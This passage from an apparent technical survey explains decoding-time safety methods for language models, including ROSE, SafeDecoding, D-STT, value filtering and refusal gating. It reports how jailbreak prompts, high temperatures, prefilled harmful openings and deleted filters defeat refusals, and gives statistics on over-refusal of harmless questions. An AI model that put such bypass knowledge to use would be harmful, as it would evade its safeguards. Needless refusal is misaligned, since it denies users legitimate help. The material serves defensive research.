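| Year of birth | 0.399 | 0.19999 | 0.69 |
| Piece of code | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 4.61 |

The subtraction correctly scores the year above the repetition, even though the expert ranks the year second. But the piece of code gets by far the highest score, because its probability, though tiny under both models, is a hundred times higher under the expert than under the amateur. The cutoff of 0.1 × 0.600 = 0.06 removes the code, leaving the year with the highest score. Li and colleagues give a real case in which "NetMessage", with a probability of three in a billion, outscored every sensible word.

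The subtraction also fails when both models strongly favor the correct token. After the fragment "unic", each gives "orn" a probability of about 99%, so "orn" scores almost zero and worse tokens score higher. The cutoff prevents this error too, because it excludes every token with less than a tenth of the probability of "orn", which rules out all the others.

Human raters judged text from contrastive decoding more coherent than top-p text 2.6 times as often as the reverse, though the contrastive text had a somewhat less varied vocabulary. The models were GPT-2 and OPT, which had no refusal training.

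### Subtracting the effect of a harmful prompt

In ROSE, a safety version of the method, both sets of scores come from the same model. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, run the model once with ordinary safe instructions before the user's request, and once with a "reverse" prompt that describes an assistant with no regard for safety. The new logit of each token is

*u*′ᵢ = *u*ᵢ − *w*·*h*ᵢ

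where *u*ᵢ is its logit under the safe instructions, *h*ᵢ is its logit under the reverse prompt, and *w* is a weight, normally 0.5 for written replies. In terms of probabilities, this divides each token's probability by the square root of its probability under the reverse prompt, then rescales.

Suppose that after a harmful request the model has a 40% chance of starting a refusal and a 60% chance of starting an answer, and that with the reverse prompt these chances are 5% and 95%. The odds of answering are then 1.5 with the original prompt and 19 with the reverse prompt. Contrastive decoding reduces the original odds to 1.5/√19 = 0.34, which raises the chance of a refusal from 40% to 74%.

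The same arithmetic can cause over-refusal. If a harmless question has a 10% chance of a refusal under the safe instructions and a 1% chance under the reverse prompt, ROSE raises the chance to 53%, so greedy decoding produces a refusal instead of an answer.

ROSE has no cutoff, which matters if the software draws tokens at random. Where the reverse prompt makes no difference, the new logit is *u*ᵢ − 0.5*u*ᵢ = 0.5*u*ᵢ, which flattens the distribution exactly as a temperature of 2 would. Zhong and colleagues always took the top token, which this flattening doesn't change. With random draws, it would make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Multiplying *u*ᵢ by 1.5 would cancel the flattening, and a cutoff like the one in contrastive decoding would exclude the unlikely tokens.

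Zhong and colleagues tested models of 7 to 20 billion parameters and used ChatGPT to judge whether each reply was harmful. The 13-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, an early open chat model, improved the most. Its share of safe replies to one set of harmful questions rose from 60.3% to 74.3%. Models with more safety training improved less. On a multiple-choice test of values called CValues, Alpaca 7B improved by 3.7 points and Qwen 7B by 0.06.

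Alpaca's answers to ordinary instructions also scored slightly higher with ROSE. This is weak evidence about over-refusal, because most ordinary instructions do not look harmful. Zhong and colleagues reported XSTest results only for the unsafe questions.

*Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) kept ROSE's formula but replaced the two handwritten prompts with learned soft prompts, which are strings of numerical vectors used in place of an instruction's words. ChatGPT wrote 100 safe and 100 unsafe requests, and a model replied to each under three instructions, which gave 600 examples. One soft prompt was trained to make refusals of the unsafe requests more likely and answers less likely, and the other was trained to do the opposite. Both were also trained on normal answers to the safe requests, to discourage needless refusals. The model's weights stayed fixed,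 and the training took under three minutes per model.

The test covered seven models and 500 harmful requests. These are the average shares of replies that ChatGPT judged harmless:

| Scores subtracted | Harmless replies |
|---|---|
| None (safe instructions only) | 71.4% |
| Same model with a handwritten opposite prompt | 84.4% |
| Same model with no instructions | 85.4% |
| Learned pair of prompts | 92.4% |

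Subtracting a run with the handwritten opposite prompt, which is essentially ROSE's method, did no better than subtracting a run with no instructions. Subtracting a run with no instructions magnifies whatever change the safe instructions make, and that alone seems to account for most of the gain. ROSE's tests partly support this. On CValues, Alpaca 7B scored 68.8% with ordinary decoding, 71.4% when the subtracted run had no instructions, 71.7% when it had random words and 72.5% when it had the reverse prompt. But on a second test, subtracting a run with no instructions lowered the score.

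Subtraction also cannot make a model refuse if it would hardly ever refuse on its own. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the learned safe prompt and only subtracted the harmful one, a version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmless replies to 15% to 19% of requests, compared with 93% to 96% for the full method.

The checks on harmless use were small. On 100 ordinary instructions, two models did as well with the method as without it, while a third, Guanaco 7B, won 85% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 92%. Any harmless reply also counted as a success in the safety figures, so evasive or garbled text would have raised them. Both this method and ROSE process every token twice, so generation takes more computation.

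### Mixing in a safety-trained expert

SafeDecoding raises the probability of refusal tokens that already rank fairly high, and it uses a retrained copy of the model as its expert. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests, had the original model write two refusals of each, and briefly trained the copy on the refusals that GPT-4 confirmed.

At each step, the software lists the top *k* tokens of both models and increases *k* until the lists share at least five. The shared tokens form the candidate set. This keeps out tokens that only one model ranks highly. Each candidate then gets the score

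*p*ᵢ + *w*(*e*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is its probability under the original model, *e*ᵢ its probability under the expert, and *w* is 3. In this invented case, the original model is about to answer a harmful request:

| Token | Original | Expert | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.02 | −1.74 |
| "I" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2.75 |
| Three others, each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Greedy decoding now picks "I", and the model probably goes on to refuse. For a harmless request, the two models should mostly agree, so the scores should hardly change.

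Random sampling is less straightforward, because the software has to turn negative scores into probabilities. If it used a softmax, "I" would get 83% and the three other tokens 16% between them, although both models gave those three only 3%. Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding for their main results. When they used top-p sampling, SafeDecoding became somewhat less effective as *p* rose.

SafeDecoding uses the expert only for the first two tokens and then returns to normal decoding. This limits the extra time to 3% for Llama 2 and 7% for Vicuna. It also limits the influence of the expert, which refuses many harmless requests. Used alone, Vicuna's expert scored 3.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a general test of chat quality, compared with 6.70 for the original model and 6.63 for SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding lowered Llama 2's score more, from 6.38 to 6.07.

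In the 2024 safety tests, Vicuna failed to refuse between 40% and 100% of the time on six kinds of prompts written to get past safeguards. SafeDecoding cut this to between 0% and 9%. It did much less for Dolphin, a model that its developer had trained not to refuse. On one set of plainly worded harmful requests, Dolphin's rate of failing to refuse fell from 89% to 51%.

Those percentages come from phrase matching, which would normally score a reply as safe even if the model first refused and then complied. Xu and colleagues report 31 such replies out of 250 and call them rare, although that is 12%. GPT-4's separate harm ratings, which did not depend on the opening words, also fell sharply for Vicuna, so the improvement was real, but the percentages may overstate it.

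Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) found that SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 20.0% to 28.4%, as judged by another language model. Phrase matching showed a rise from 26.8% to 65.6%, perhaps because many replies contained both an apology and an answer.

*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that SafeDecoding reduced quality more than Xu and colleagues had reported. On Just-Eval, a set of ordinary instructions for which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 5, SafeDecoding lowered Llama 2's average from 4.11 to 3.56, while Xu and colleagues had measured a drop from 4.45 to 4.32. With Gemma 2, a newer model, SafeDecoding often ended the reply before producing any text.

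### A small expert that watches the whole reply

SafeDecoding's expert has learned only to open with a refusal, so it helps little once a harmful answer has begun. Recovery training, described earlier, teaches a model to stop partway through such an answer, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Wang, Zhu and Cheng instead train a small model this way and use it to guide the large one. They used TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, to guide Llama 2 and Vicuna. The two models need not come from the same family, but they must share a vocabulary.

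Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) also saves time. The small model writes three tokens ahead, and the large model checks all three at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. SSD uses SafeDecoding's formula to combine the two models' probabilities, and accepts the small model's tokens until one differs from the token chosen from the combined probabilities. It then uses the chosen token instead and starts again from there.

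The software calculates the share of accepted tokens after every seven tokens, and treats a low share as a sign that the request may be harmful. The share is high on harmless requests because both models usually favour a helpful answer. It falls on harmful requests, where the small model favours refusal while the large one may favour answering.

While the share is high, candidates come from the intersection of the two models' top tokens. If the large model's favourite tokens are missing from the intersection, the software uses the large model's own top ten, so that the small model's limited knowledge does not remove a good word. When the share drops below a threshold, initially 0.6, the software switches to the union of the two top-ten lists and gives the small model more weight. The union can include a refusal token that the large model ranks far down, which an intersection would leave out.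 (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix has the two cases the wrong way round.)

Every reply starts with the intersection, so a switch cannot happen before the eighth token. A method that worked only on the opening of a reply would fail because of this delay, but the small model has learned to begin a refusal partway through.

Wang and colleagues tested this by giving each model a harmful request together with the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer. The table shows how often the model carried on with harmful content:

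| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | Large model retrained | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.8% | not tested | 1.5% | 5.9% |

SafeDecoding made no difference, as its design would suggest. SSD came close to full retraining on the Llama models and beat it on Vicuna. It also harmed performance at mathematics much less. On the GSM8K school problems, Llama 3.1's score fell from 81.8% to 75.2% with SSD and to 10.3% with retraining. The size of the drop with retraining suggests that the retraining recipe suited the model badly. SSD cut the time per token by 8% to 29%, with the largest reduction on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

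It is less clear how much SSD increases over-refusal. In Wang and colleagues' own test, Llama 2's refusals of harmless XSTest questions rose only from 20.0% to 20.8%. *Please refuse to answer me!* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that SSD raised Llama 3 8B's refusals of the same questions from 5.2% to 49.6% but made little difference on Gemma 2 and Qwen3. The increase may therefore depend on how well the small model suits the large one, and a developer would have to measure it for each pair.

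### Fixing only the first token

Gu, Wang and colleagues propose D-STT, which relies on how uniform refusals are and needs no second model or subtraction. They collect refusals from a model, count how often each token comes first, and draw the first token of every reply in proportion to those counts. The model generates the rest with normal decoding.

For most recent models, this means starting every reply with "I". In the researchers' samples, all the refusals from Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 began that way. The software does not check whether a request is harmful, so replies to harmless requests also start with "I", as in "I can help with that".

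D-STT works when the model, after starting its reply with "I", usually refuses harmful requests and usually helps with harmless ones. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful request with "I" 5% of the time and refuses in 90% of those cases. Fixing "I" as the first token raises the chance of a refusal from about 5% to 90%. D-STT can also cause needless refusals when replies to a harmless request rarely start with "I" but are often refusals when they do. If 2% of replies start with "I" and half of those are refusals, D-STT raises the chance of a needless refusal from about 1% to 50%.

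Gu and colleagues tested eight kinds of prompts written to get past safeguards. Averaged over the eight, these are the percentages of replies in which phrase matching found no refusal:

| Model | No defence | SafeDecoding | D-STT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 78.5 | 14.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.8 | 29.3 | 15.0 |

SafeDecoding was clearly weaker on Qwen2.5 than on the two older models Xu and colleagues used. D-STT did better on all three models, but with it Qwen2.5 still failed to refuse 38% of the time on two of the eight kinds.

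D-STT forces a reply to start with the usual first word of a refusal, but the reply could still turn harmful after that. Two people checked for this by reading 50 replies from each model that phrase matching had scored as safe, and they found no such case. By the Clopper–Pearson formula given earlier, the rate for any one model could still be as high as 7%.

The cost on harmless requests varied more between models. The table shows the percentage of safe XSTest questions that each model refused and the percentage of HumanEval programming problems that it solved:

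| Model | XSTest refused, no defence | XSTest refused, D-STT | HumanEval, no defence | HumanEval, D-STT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.2 | 42.4 | 14.0 | 12.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 34.0 | 36.0 | 16.5 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 | 4.0 | 72.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 20.8 | 58.5 | 51.8 |

Gemma 2 refused 22 more of the 250 harmless questions, and Qwen2.5 lost almost nine points on programming. These changes are too large to fit Gu and colleagues' description of the refusal rates as nearly unchanged and the programming loss as extremely marginal. The programming scores were measured after software had deleted the opening sentence so that the remaining code could run. Accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems did not change for three of the four models, and Llama 2's average mark on ordinary instructions fell only from 4.11 to 4.05.

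Llama 2's figure without any defence, 41.2%, is about twice the 20.0% that Wang and colleagues found for the same model and questions. Standing instructions and scoring methods can both affect such figures, so it is safest to compare defences within a single study.

Fixing the first token should also protect refusals a little when the temperature is high, although the temperature would still affect every later token. Howard and colleagues found that 43% of Qwen2.5's samples at *T* = 2 departed from the greedy refusal within four tokens. If the chance of departing is the same at each of the four, fixing the first would lower that figure to about 34%.

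### Adding or subtracting refusals as needed

ROSE and SafeDecoding push a model towards refusal on every request. SelfCD, a method from 2024, pushes it away from refusal on every request by subtracting the effect of a safety prompt, to reduce over-refusal. Adaptive Contrastive Decoding (AdaCD), by Qi, Lyu and colleagues, is designed to choose the direction for each request and needs no training.

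They noticed the reverse of what Xu and colleagues had seen. When Qwen3 8B wrongly refused a question about killing someone in a video game, "Sure" was still among the five most likely first tokens, with a probability of 0.41%.

AdaCD runs the model without any instructions and again with the instruction "Please refuse to answer me!" Subtracting the first set of logits from the second and applying a softmax gives *d*ᵢ, which is large for tokens that the instruction makes more likely. The score of each token is then

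*r*ᵢ + *w*·*d*ᵢ or *r*ᵢ − *w*·*d*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is its probability with the instruction and *w* is 4.5. The software adds if both runs have the same top token and the run without instructions gives its top token at least 90% as much probability as the other run does. Otherwise it subtracts. It does this only for the first few tokens, and it removes very unlikely ones with a cutoff like the one in contrastive decoding.

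In effect, AdaCD tests how firmly the model refuses without an instruction to do so. In a simplified example, the model chooses between a refusal token and an answer token. If the refusal token has a probability of 97% without the instruction and 99% with it, AdaCD adds, and the model refuses. If the probabilities are 55% and 90%, AdaCD subtracts. The refusal token's score becomes 0.90 − 4.5 × 0.88 = −3.06 and the answer token's becomes 0.10 − 4.5 × 0.12 = −0.44, so the model answers, although ordinary greedy decoding would have refused.

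The test used three sets of harmless requests that look harmful and three sets of harmful ones. These are the average percentages that each model refused:

| Model | Harmless, no change | Harmless, SelfCD | Harmless, AdaCD | Harmful, no change | Harmful, SelfCD | Harmful, AdaCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.6 | 19.9 | 16.6 | 99.3 | 91.5 | 99.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.2 | 36.5 | 33.0 | 99.7 | 94.5 | 99.9 |
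| Qwen3 8B | 14.8 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 99.4 | 93.4 | 99.7 |

AdaCD reduced over-refusal more than SelfCD did and, unlike SelfCD, kept almost all the refusals of harmful requests. AdaCD cannot correct the model's confident mistakes, because its rule treats a firm refusal of a harmless question the same as a firm refusal of a harmful one. That may be why Gemma 2 still refused 63% of the hardest set of harmless questions, down from 79%.

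The rule also doesn't distinguish a harmful request that the model refuses only hesitantly from a harmless question. At 55%, it would turn either refusal into an answer. The results of Qi and colleagues were unlikely to show this problem, because all three models already refused more than 99% of the harmful requests. Larsen's borderline prompts, which drew refusals on some runs and answers on others, would be a harder test.

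## Whether safer decoding can leave quality intact

Most of the defences in the previous section also change replies to harmless requests, and some made models refuse more of these requests or solve fewer programming problems. Every defence must at least replace the unsafe replies. A simple formula for the smallest possible change helps show how much of the lost quality is avoidable.

### The smallest possible change

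The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare trained models with their base models, can also measure how far a decoding method moves a model from its normal behaviour. Suppose a rule permits only some tokens at one step, and these tokens have a total probability of *Z*. The software removes the others and divides each permitted probability by *Z*, as in any truncation. If *q*ᵢ is the new probability of token *i*, then *q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ = 1/*Z* for every permitted token, and the divergence is

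*D* = Σᵢ *q*ᵢ ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) = ln(1/*Z*) · Σᵢ *q*ᵢ = −ln *Z*

Removing 1% of the probability therefore changes the distribution by 0.01 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Removing half changes it by 0.69 nats, and removing 99% changes it by 4.6 nats.

Among all methods that exclude the same tokens, rescaling the probabilities of the permitted tokens changes the model's distribution the least, as measured by KL divergence. The rescaled distribution diverges from the original by −ln *Z*, where *Z* is the total probability the model originally gave the permitted tokens. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves that any other distribution over those tokens diverges by −ln *Z* plus its divergence from the rescaled one, which is never negative.

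The formula also works for whole replies. If a model has a 1% chance of replying unsafely to a request, removing every unsafe reply produces a KL divergence of 0.01 nats from the original distribution. This moves only 1% of the probability, so the average of any quality score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 0.01. If the model never replies unsafely to a request, the divergence is zero. If it replies unsafely 99% of the time, the divergence is 4.6 nats, but most of that change is what the developer wants.

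Small changes at separate steps add up. A rule that removes 1% of the probability at each of 128 steps produces a KL divergence of 1.29 nats from the original model, as much as removing replies that hold 72% of the total probability at once. A good safety rule should therefore leave most steps unchanged.

Decoding can diverge from the model's original distribution without making the text worse. In the test on human-written text, top-p at 0.9 removed about 8% of the probability per step, a divergence of at least 0.08 nats each time, yet truncation often improves text. A safety rule could cause much less divergence if unsafe continuations are rare and the software can recognise them. Recognising them is the hard part, because the software has to classify a reply before the model has finished it.

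### Truncating by predicted safety

Einbinder and colleagues propose value-filtered decoding, which truncates by predicted safety instead of probability. It relies on a value function:

*V*ₜ = the probability that the finished reply will be safe, given the prompt and the first *t* tokens

This assumes that the model writes the rest of the reply in its usual way. At each step, the rule keeps the tokens that would leave the value at or above a threshold *c*:

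*C* = {*i* : *V*ₜ ≥ *c* if token *i* comes next}

The software then rescales the remaining probabilities as usual.

In the earlier two-token example, the model opens with a refusal with probability 0.96 and an answer with probability 0.04. Suppose that replies starting with the refusal token end safely 99.9% of the time, and replies starting with the answer token 10% of the time. With *c* = 0.5, the value filter removes the answer token, and the resulting distribution has a KL divergence of −ln 0.96 = 0.04 nats from the original. If the refusal instead has probability 0.04 and the answer 0.96, top-p and min-p remove the refusal token, while the value filter still removes the answer token and the divergence rises to 3.2 nats.

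Filtering can't make the average reply less safe if the values are exact. The value before a step is the average of the values after it, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Once a reply has a value of at least *c*, every token the filter removes has a value below *c*. These tokens are therefore below the average, and removing them raises it. Einbinder and colleagues apply this argument backwards from the last token to prove that, for every prompt, filtered replies are at least as likely to be safe as unfiltered ones. They also prove that the chance of a safe reply is at least *c*.

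The proof assumes that at least one token always passes. With exact values, this can fail only at the first token. After that, the current value is at least *c*, and since it is an average of the possible next tokens' values, at least one of them must also be at least *c*.

### How often the filter interferes needlessly

A reply that would have ended safely can look risky partway through, such as a story that introduces a poisoner before the plot turns harmless. If the reply's value falls below *c* at that point, the filter changes the reply even though it needed no correction.

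Einbinder and colleagues limit how often this happens. If *P* is the share of the model's ordinary replies that are safe, their bound simplifies to

share of safe replies changed ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*) · (1 − *P*)/*P*

For prompts that get a safe reply 99% of the time, the second factor is 0.01/0.99 = 0.0101. With a threshold of 0.5, the first factor is 1, so the filter changes at most about 1% of safe replies. With a threshold of 0.9, the first factor is 9, and the limit rises to about 9%.

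The proof tracks the odds that a reply will end unsafely. Among replies that end safely, these odds behave like a fair game: their expected next level equals their current one. Because the odds are never negative, Ville's inequality, a standard result about such games, gives them at most a 1/*L* chance of ever growing *L*-fold. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 99. For the value to fall to 0.5, they must reach 1 to 1, a 99-fold increase, which happens in at most 1/99 of safe replies. For the value to fall to 0.9, they must reach only 1 to 9, an 11-fold increase, so the limit is 1/11.

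The bound is much weaker for models that are often unsafe. In two of the three data sets that Einbinder and colleagues used, about 86% of ordinary replies were safe. For those data sets, the bound is 16% at a threshold of 0.5 and above 100% at 0.9, where it gives no protection.

### Filtering compared with reweighting

The usual alternative is to multiply each token's probability by exp(λ*V*), where *V* is the value after that token and λ sets the strength, and then rescale. This raises the average value at a step to a chosen level with the least divergence from the original distribution, whereas the filter requires every token to reach that level.

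Reweighting changes the odds even between two acceptable tokens. With λ = 10, it multiplies the odds of a token with a value of 0.99 over one with a value of 0.95 by exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49. The filter would leave those odds unchanged.

Errors in the predicted values also affect the two methods differently. Under reweighting with λ = 10, errors of up to 0.1 can shift as much as 46% of the probability at one step. The same errors affect the filter only if a token's true value is within 0.1 of the threshold. When many tokens are that close, the filter can be more sensitive to errors than reweighting, because a small error removes a token completely.

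Einbinder and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to the predictions. The filter gave more harmless replies than reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, they set λ to only 0.2 for reweighting. By their formula, a prediction error could then move at most 10% of the probability at a step, so the experiment hardly tested the weakness that the theory describes.

### What happens with a learned predictor

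Nobody can calculate the true value function, because that would mean considering every possible way to finish a reply. Einbinder and colleagues trained a small network to estimate it from the model's internal state. They trained the network on 16 to 24 sampled replies to each of 5,000 prompts, and another language model labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

The proofs above do not cover estimated values, so the researchers set the threshold by a different method, conformal risk control. They ran the predictor over a separate set of safe replies and recorded the lowest value it gave during each one. They chose the highest threshold that would have interfered with no more than a fixed share of these replies, such as 25%. This limit holds on average for new safe replies if the new prompts resemble the old ones, no matter how poor the predictor is. But a poor predictor makes the filter less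 useful, because the threshold must be low to stay within the limit.

At each step, the software draws one token and accepts it if it passes. If it fails, the software draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest predicted value.

The table shows results for HH-RLHF, a collection of requests published by Anthropic. Without the filter, 84% of replies were harmless.

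| Budget for changing safe replies | Harmless replies | Helpful replies | Replies left unchanged | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% | 68.9 |
| 25% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% | 65.4 |
| 45% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% | 61.7 |
| 65% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% | 57.4 |
| 85% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% | 44.7 |

With the 5% budget, the filter changed about a sixth of the replies without making them measurably safer. It raised the harmless share to 93.5% only by changing more than half of the replies. A perfect filter would have changed only the 16% that were unsafe. On another data set, BeaverTails, even the 25% budget did not help (85.5% harmless, compared with 86% unfiltered), but the 45% budget raised the harmless share to 90.0%.

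The predictor's errors explain much of this gap. It ranked a safe reply above an unsafe one about 95% of the time, but its probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, which matters because the rule compares them with a fixed threshold.

The fall in helpful replies is harder to interpret because the judge was told to count compliance with a harmful request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful. Even a perfect filter would therefore have lowered this score. Similarity to the model's original replies is a better guide to lost quality. On that measure, value-filtered decoding clearly beat three rival methods, all of which changed every reply. Its balance between safety and helpfulness was roughly the same as theirs, and on the third data set, PKU-SafeRLHF, it had no advantage.

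The filter can also make a safe reply unsafe. When a user asked how to make a Molotov cocktail, the original model declined and suggested safer projects. With the filter on, a token partway through that refusal was rejected, and the model began to describe the device instead. Better predictions would make such cases rarer but would not rule them out, because the safety theorem applies to the average reply, and any single random replacement may be worse than the original continuation.

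Checking safety this way can be fast. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes small predictors that read the internal states of 29 open models as the models generate text, adding less than 0.5% overhead. The overhead is low partly because the model has already computed those states. A value filter requires more computation because the model must also process the tokens that the filter then rejects. This is one reason generation slowed as the filter became stricter.

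### Keeping the refusals the model already gives

A developer who is satisfied with a model's refusals under greedy decoding may not need to predict safety. Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding only to stop a high temperature from undoing those refusals.

The software first generates a few tokens greedily and compares them with a list of known refusal openings. If the greedy text begins with "I", it could still become "I'm sorry", so the software continues. If the text can't match any opening on the list, as when it begins with "Here", the software discards it and samples a reply from the original prompt at the requested temperature. If the text keeps matching an opening, the software finishes the greedy reply and returns it.

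The list combines standard phrases with 2 to 20 openings learned for each model. Howard and colleagues kept a learned opening only if at least 98% of the training replies that began with it were refusals.

When the software passes a prompt to ordinary sampling, the distribution of replies is unchanged, so the divergence is zero. The distribution changes only for prompts where the method returns the greedy refusal. The divergence can be large for these prompts because one fixed text replaces the full range of replies. If ordinary sampling had a one-in-a-million chance of producing that exact refusal, the divergence is 13.8 nats. Few people need varied refusals, so a large divergence does little harm in this case.

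At *T* = 2, the average share of greedy refusals that remained refusals rose from 91.9% with direct sampling to 98.3%. For prompts the model did not refuse, the software discarded only 1.4 to 3.1 greedy tokens on average, and the typical reply took 2.2% to 4.3% longer. Writing a full greedy reply first would have nearly doubled the time.

The gain is larger when someone draws many replies. The software returns the same refusal every time for a prompt that it catches, so more draws do not increase the risk. The table gives the percentage of greedily refused prompts that got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten draws at *T* = 2, and the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that each model answered:

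| Model | Any of ten, direct | Any of ten, gated | Harmless answered, direct | Harmless answered, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.1 | 11.9 | 94.2 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6 | 5.2 | 90.4 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 28.4 | 6.3 | 82.8 | 80.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 20.3 | 4.7 | 79.3 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 38.2 | 5.9 | 85.8 | 81.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.5 | 1.5 | 94.6 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 2.0 | 88.5 | 86.5 |

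As the last two columns show, the software preserves needless refusals along with useful ones. With direct sampling, the model would sometimes have answered those questions. The largest drop was on the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, where Gemma 4 E4B answered 76.6% with direct sampling and 68.5% with the gate.

Most of the remaining failures came from the unusually worded refusals described earlier, which the list missed. These made up 20.3% of greedy refusals for Qwen2.5 but only 2.5% for Llama. Across all the models, many of the missed refusals changed the subject or objected to the request without explicitly refusing at the start.

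A variant of the method skips the greedy text when a simple classifier, applied to the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, is confident enough about whether the model will refuse. It preserved about as many refusals and added at most 0.5% to the typical time. That figure excludes the classifier's running time for six of the seven models. For Llama, the increase was 0.2% with the classifier's running time included.

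Separate safety classifiers were worse than the gate at preserving refusals while leaving other prompts on ordinary sampling. Howard and colleagues tested three that flagged risky prompts and sent them to greedy decoding. Two preserved about as many refusals as the gate, but they also flagged many prompts that the model would not have refused. On JailbreakBench, one of them sent up to 77% of such prompts to greedy decoding. Across all the tests, the gate kept at least 98.1% of such prompts on ordinary sampling.

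Refusal-gated decoding can't help when the greedy reply is itself unsafe, because the software finds no refusal to preserve and samples as usual. On the harmful WildJailbreak prompts at *T* = 2, Llama refused 75.7% with the gate and 93.4% with SafeDecoding. But with SafeDecoding, Llama also refused far more harmless requests. It answered 70.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts with SafeDecoding and 91.9% with the gate. On JailbreakBench, it answered 33.9% of the harmless prompts with SafeDecoding and 86.4% with the gate.

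The gate therefore suits a developer who trusts the model's usual refusals and wants varied text for everything else. Without that trust, a developer needs to train the model better or use a method that can recognise unsafe replies.

### Guarantees about whole replies

Some researchers treat safety as a constraint on the whole reply and look for the most helpful reply that satisfies it. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for this approach, that replies can be safe with probability 1 ("almost surely").

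InferenceGuard gives each reply a safety budget. A separate model scores how unsafe the text is as the language model writes it, and the software subtracts each score from the budget. If the budget runs out, the reply receives an infinite penalty. A decoding strategy can therefore have a finite expected penalty only if its chance of running out is zero.

The theorem assumes that a strategy with a finite expected penalty exists, that costs are never negative, and that the software finds the best strategy exactly. "Safe" means only that the total cost stays within the budget, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the cost model is.

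The working version only approximates this. It samples several continuations at a time, keeps those that a trained predictor scores highest, and uses a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one. With a penalty of 1,000, a strategy with a 0.1% chance of failing loses only 1 point on average, which a more helpful reply could offset.

InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of replies within the budget for Alpaca 7B, which has no safety training, and 100% for Beaver 7B, which does. The Alpaca result is well short of almost sure safety. The Beaver result is encouraging, but the same cost model was used to guide the search and to judge whether replies were safe, so an unsafe reply that it scored as safe would have counted as a success. Ji and colleagues leave adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past safeguards, to future work.

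Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, guarantee less but make the trade-off easier to set. They score each reply by

score = *r* − λ*h*

where *r* is a reward model's rating of its helpfulness, *h* is a cost model's rating of its harmfulness, and λ is the price of harm. Suppose one reply has a helpfulness of 3 and a harm of 2, and another has a helpfulness of 2 and no harm. With λ = 0 the first wins, by 3 to 2. With λ = 0.6, the value chosen for Llama 3.2 3B, the second wins, by 2 to 1.8.

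Developers often set the harm penalty, λ, by hand. Chittepu and colleagues calculate it from sampled replies to a small set of prompts. They prove that average harm never rises as λ increases, so a simple search finds the smallest λ that keeps average harm within a chosen limit.

The proof applies to methods that reweight complete replies. Best-of-*N* sampling, which generates several replies and returns the one with the highest score, approximates such a method and reached the limit in the tests. For methods that choose one token at a time, Chittepu and colleagues call the calculated loss of quality a heuristic.

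A limit on average harm still allows rare, severe failures, so it offers little assurance to someone worried about the worst of many draws. Ninety-nine replies with a harm of 0 and one with a harm of 100 have the same average as 100 replies with a harm of 1.

Best-of-*N* with the calculated safety penalty best balanced helpfulness and safety among the decoding methods, as scored by separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under a similar constraint, did better. The token-by-token methods produced less helpful replies than the unmodified model.

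A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave almost the same scores to replies chosen with λ at 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it was rating overall quality, because its helpfulness and harmlessness scores had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the other judges. Alternatively, the improvement may have been too small to detect without a specialised cost model. Human ratings would help to show which explanation is right.

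### Who controls the sampler

These methods work only if the person running the model leaves them on. Anyone who downloads a model's weights chooses the software that picks the tokens, and can change the temperature, replace the truncation rule or delete a safety filter. The developer of an open model therefore can't rely on decoding to stop a determined user. Safety training gives more protection because it changes the weights themselves, although further training can undo it, as it did for Dolphin.

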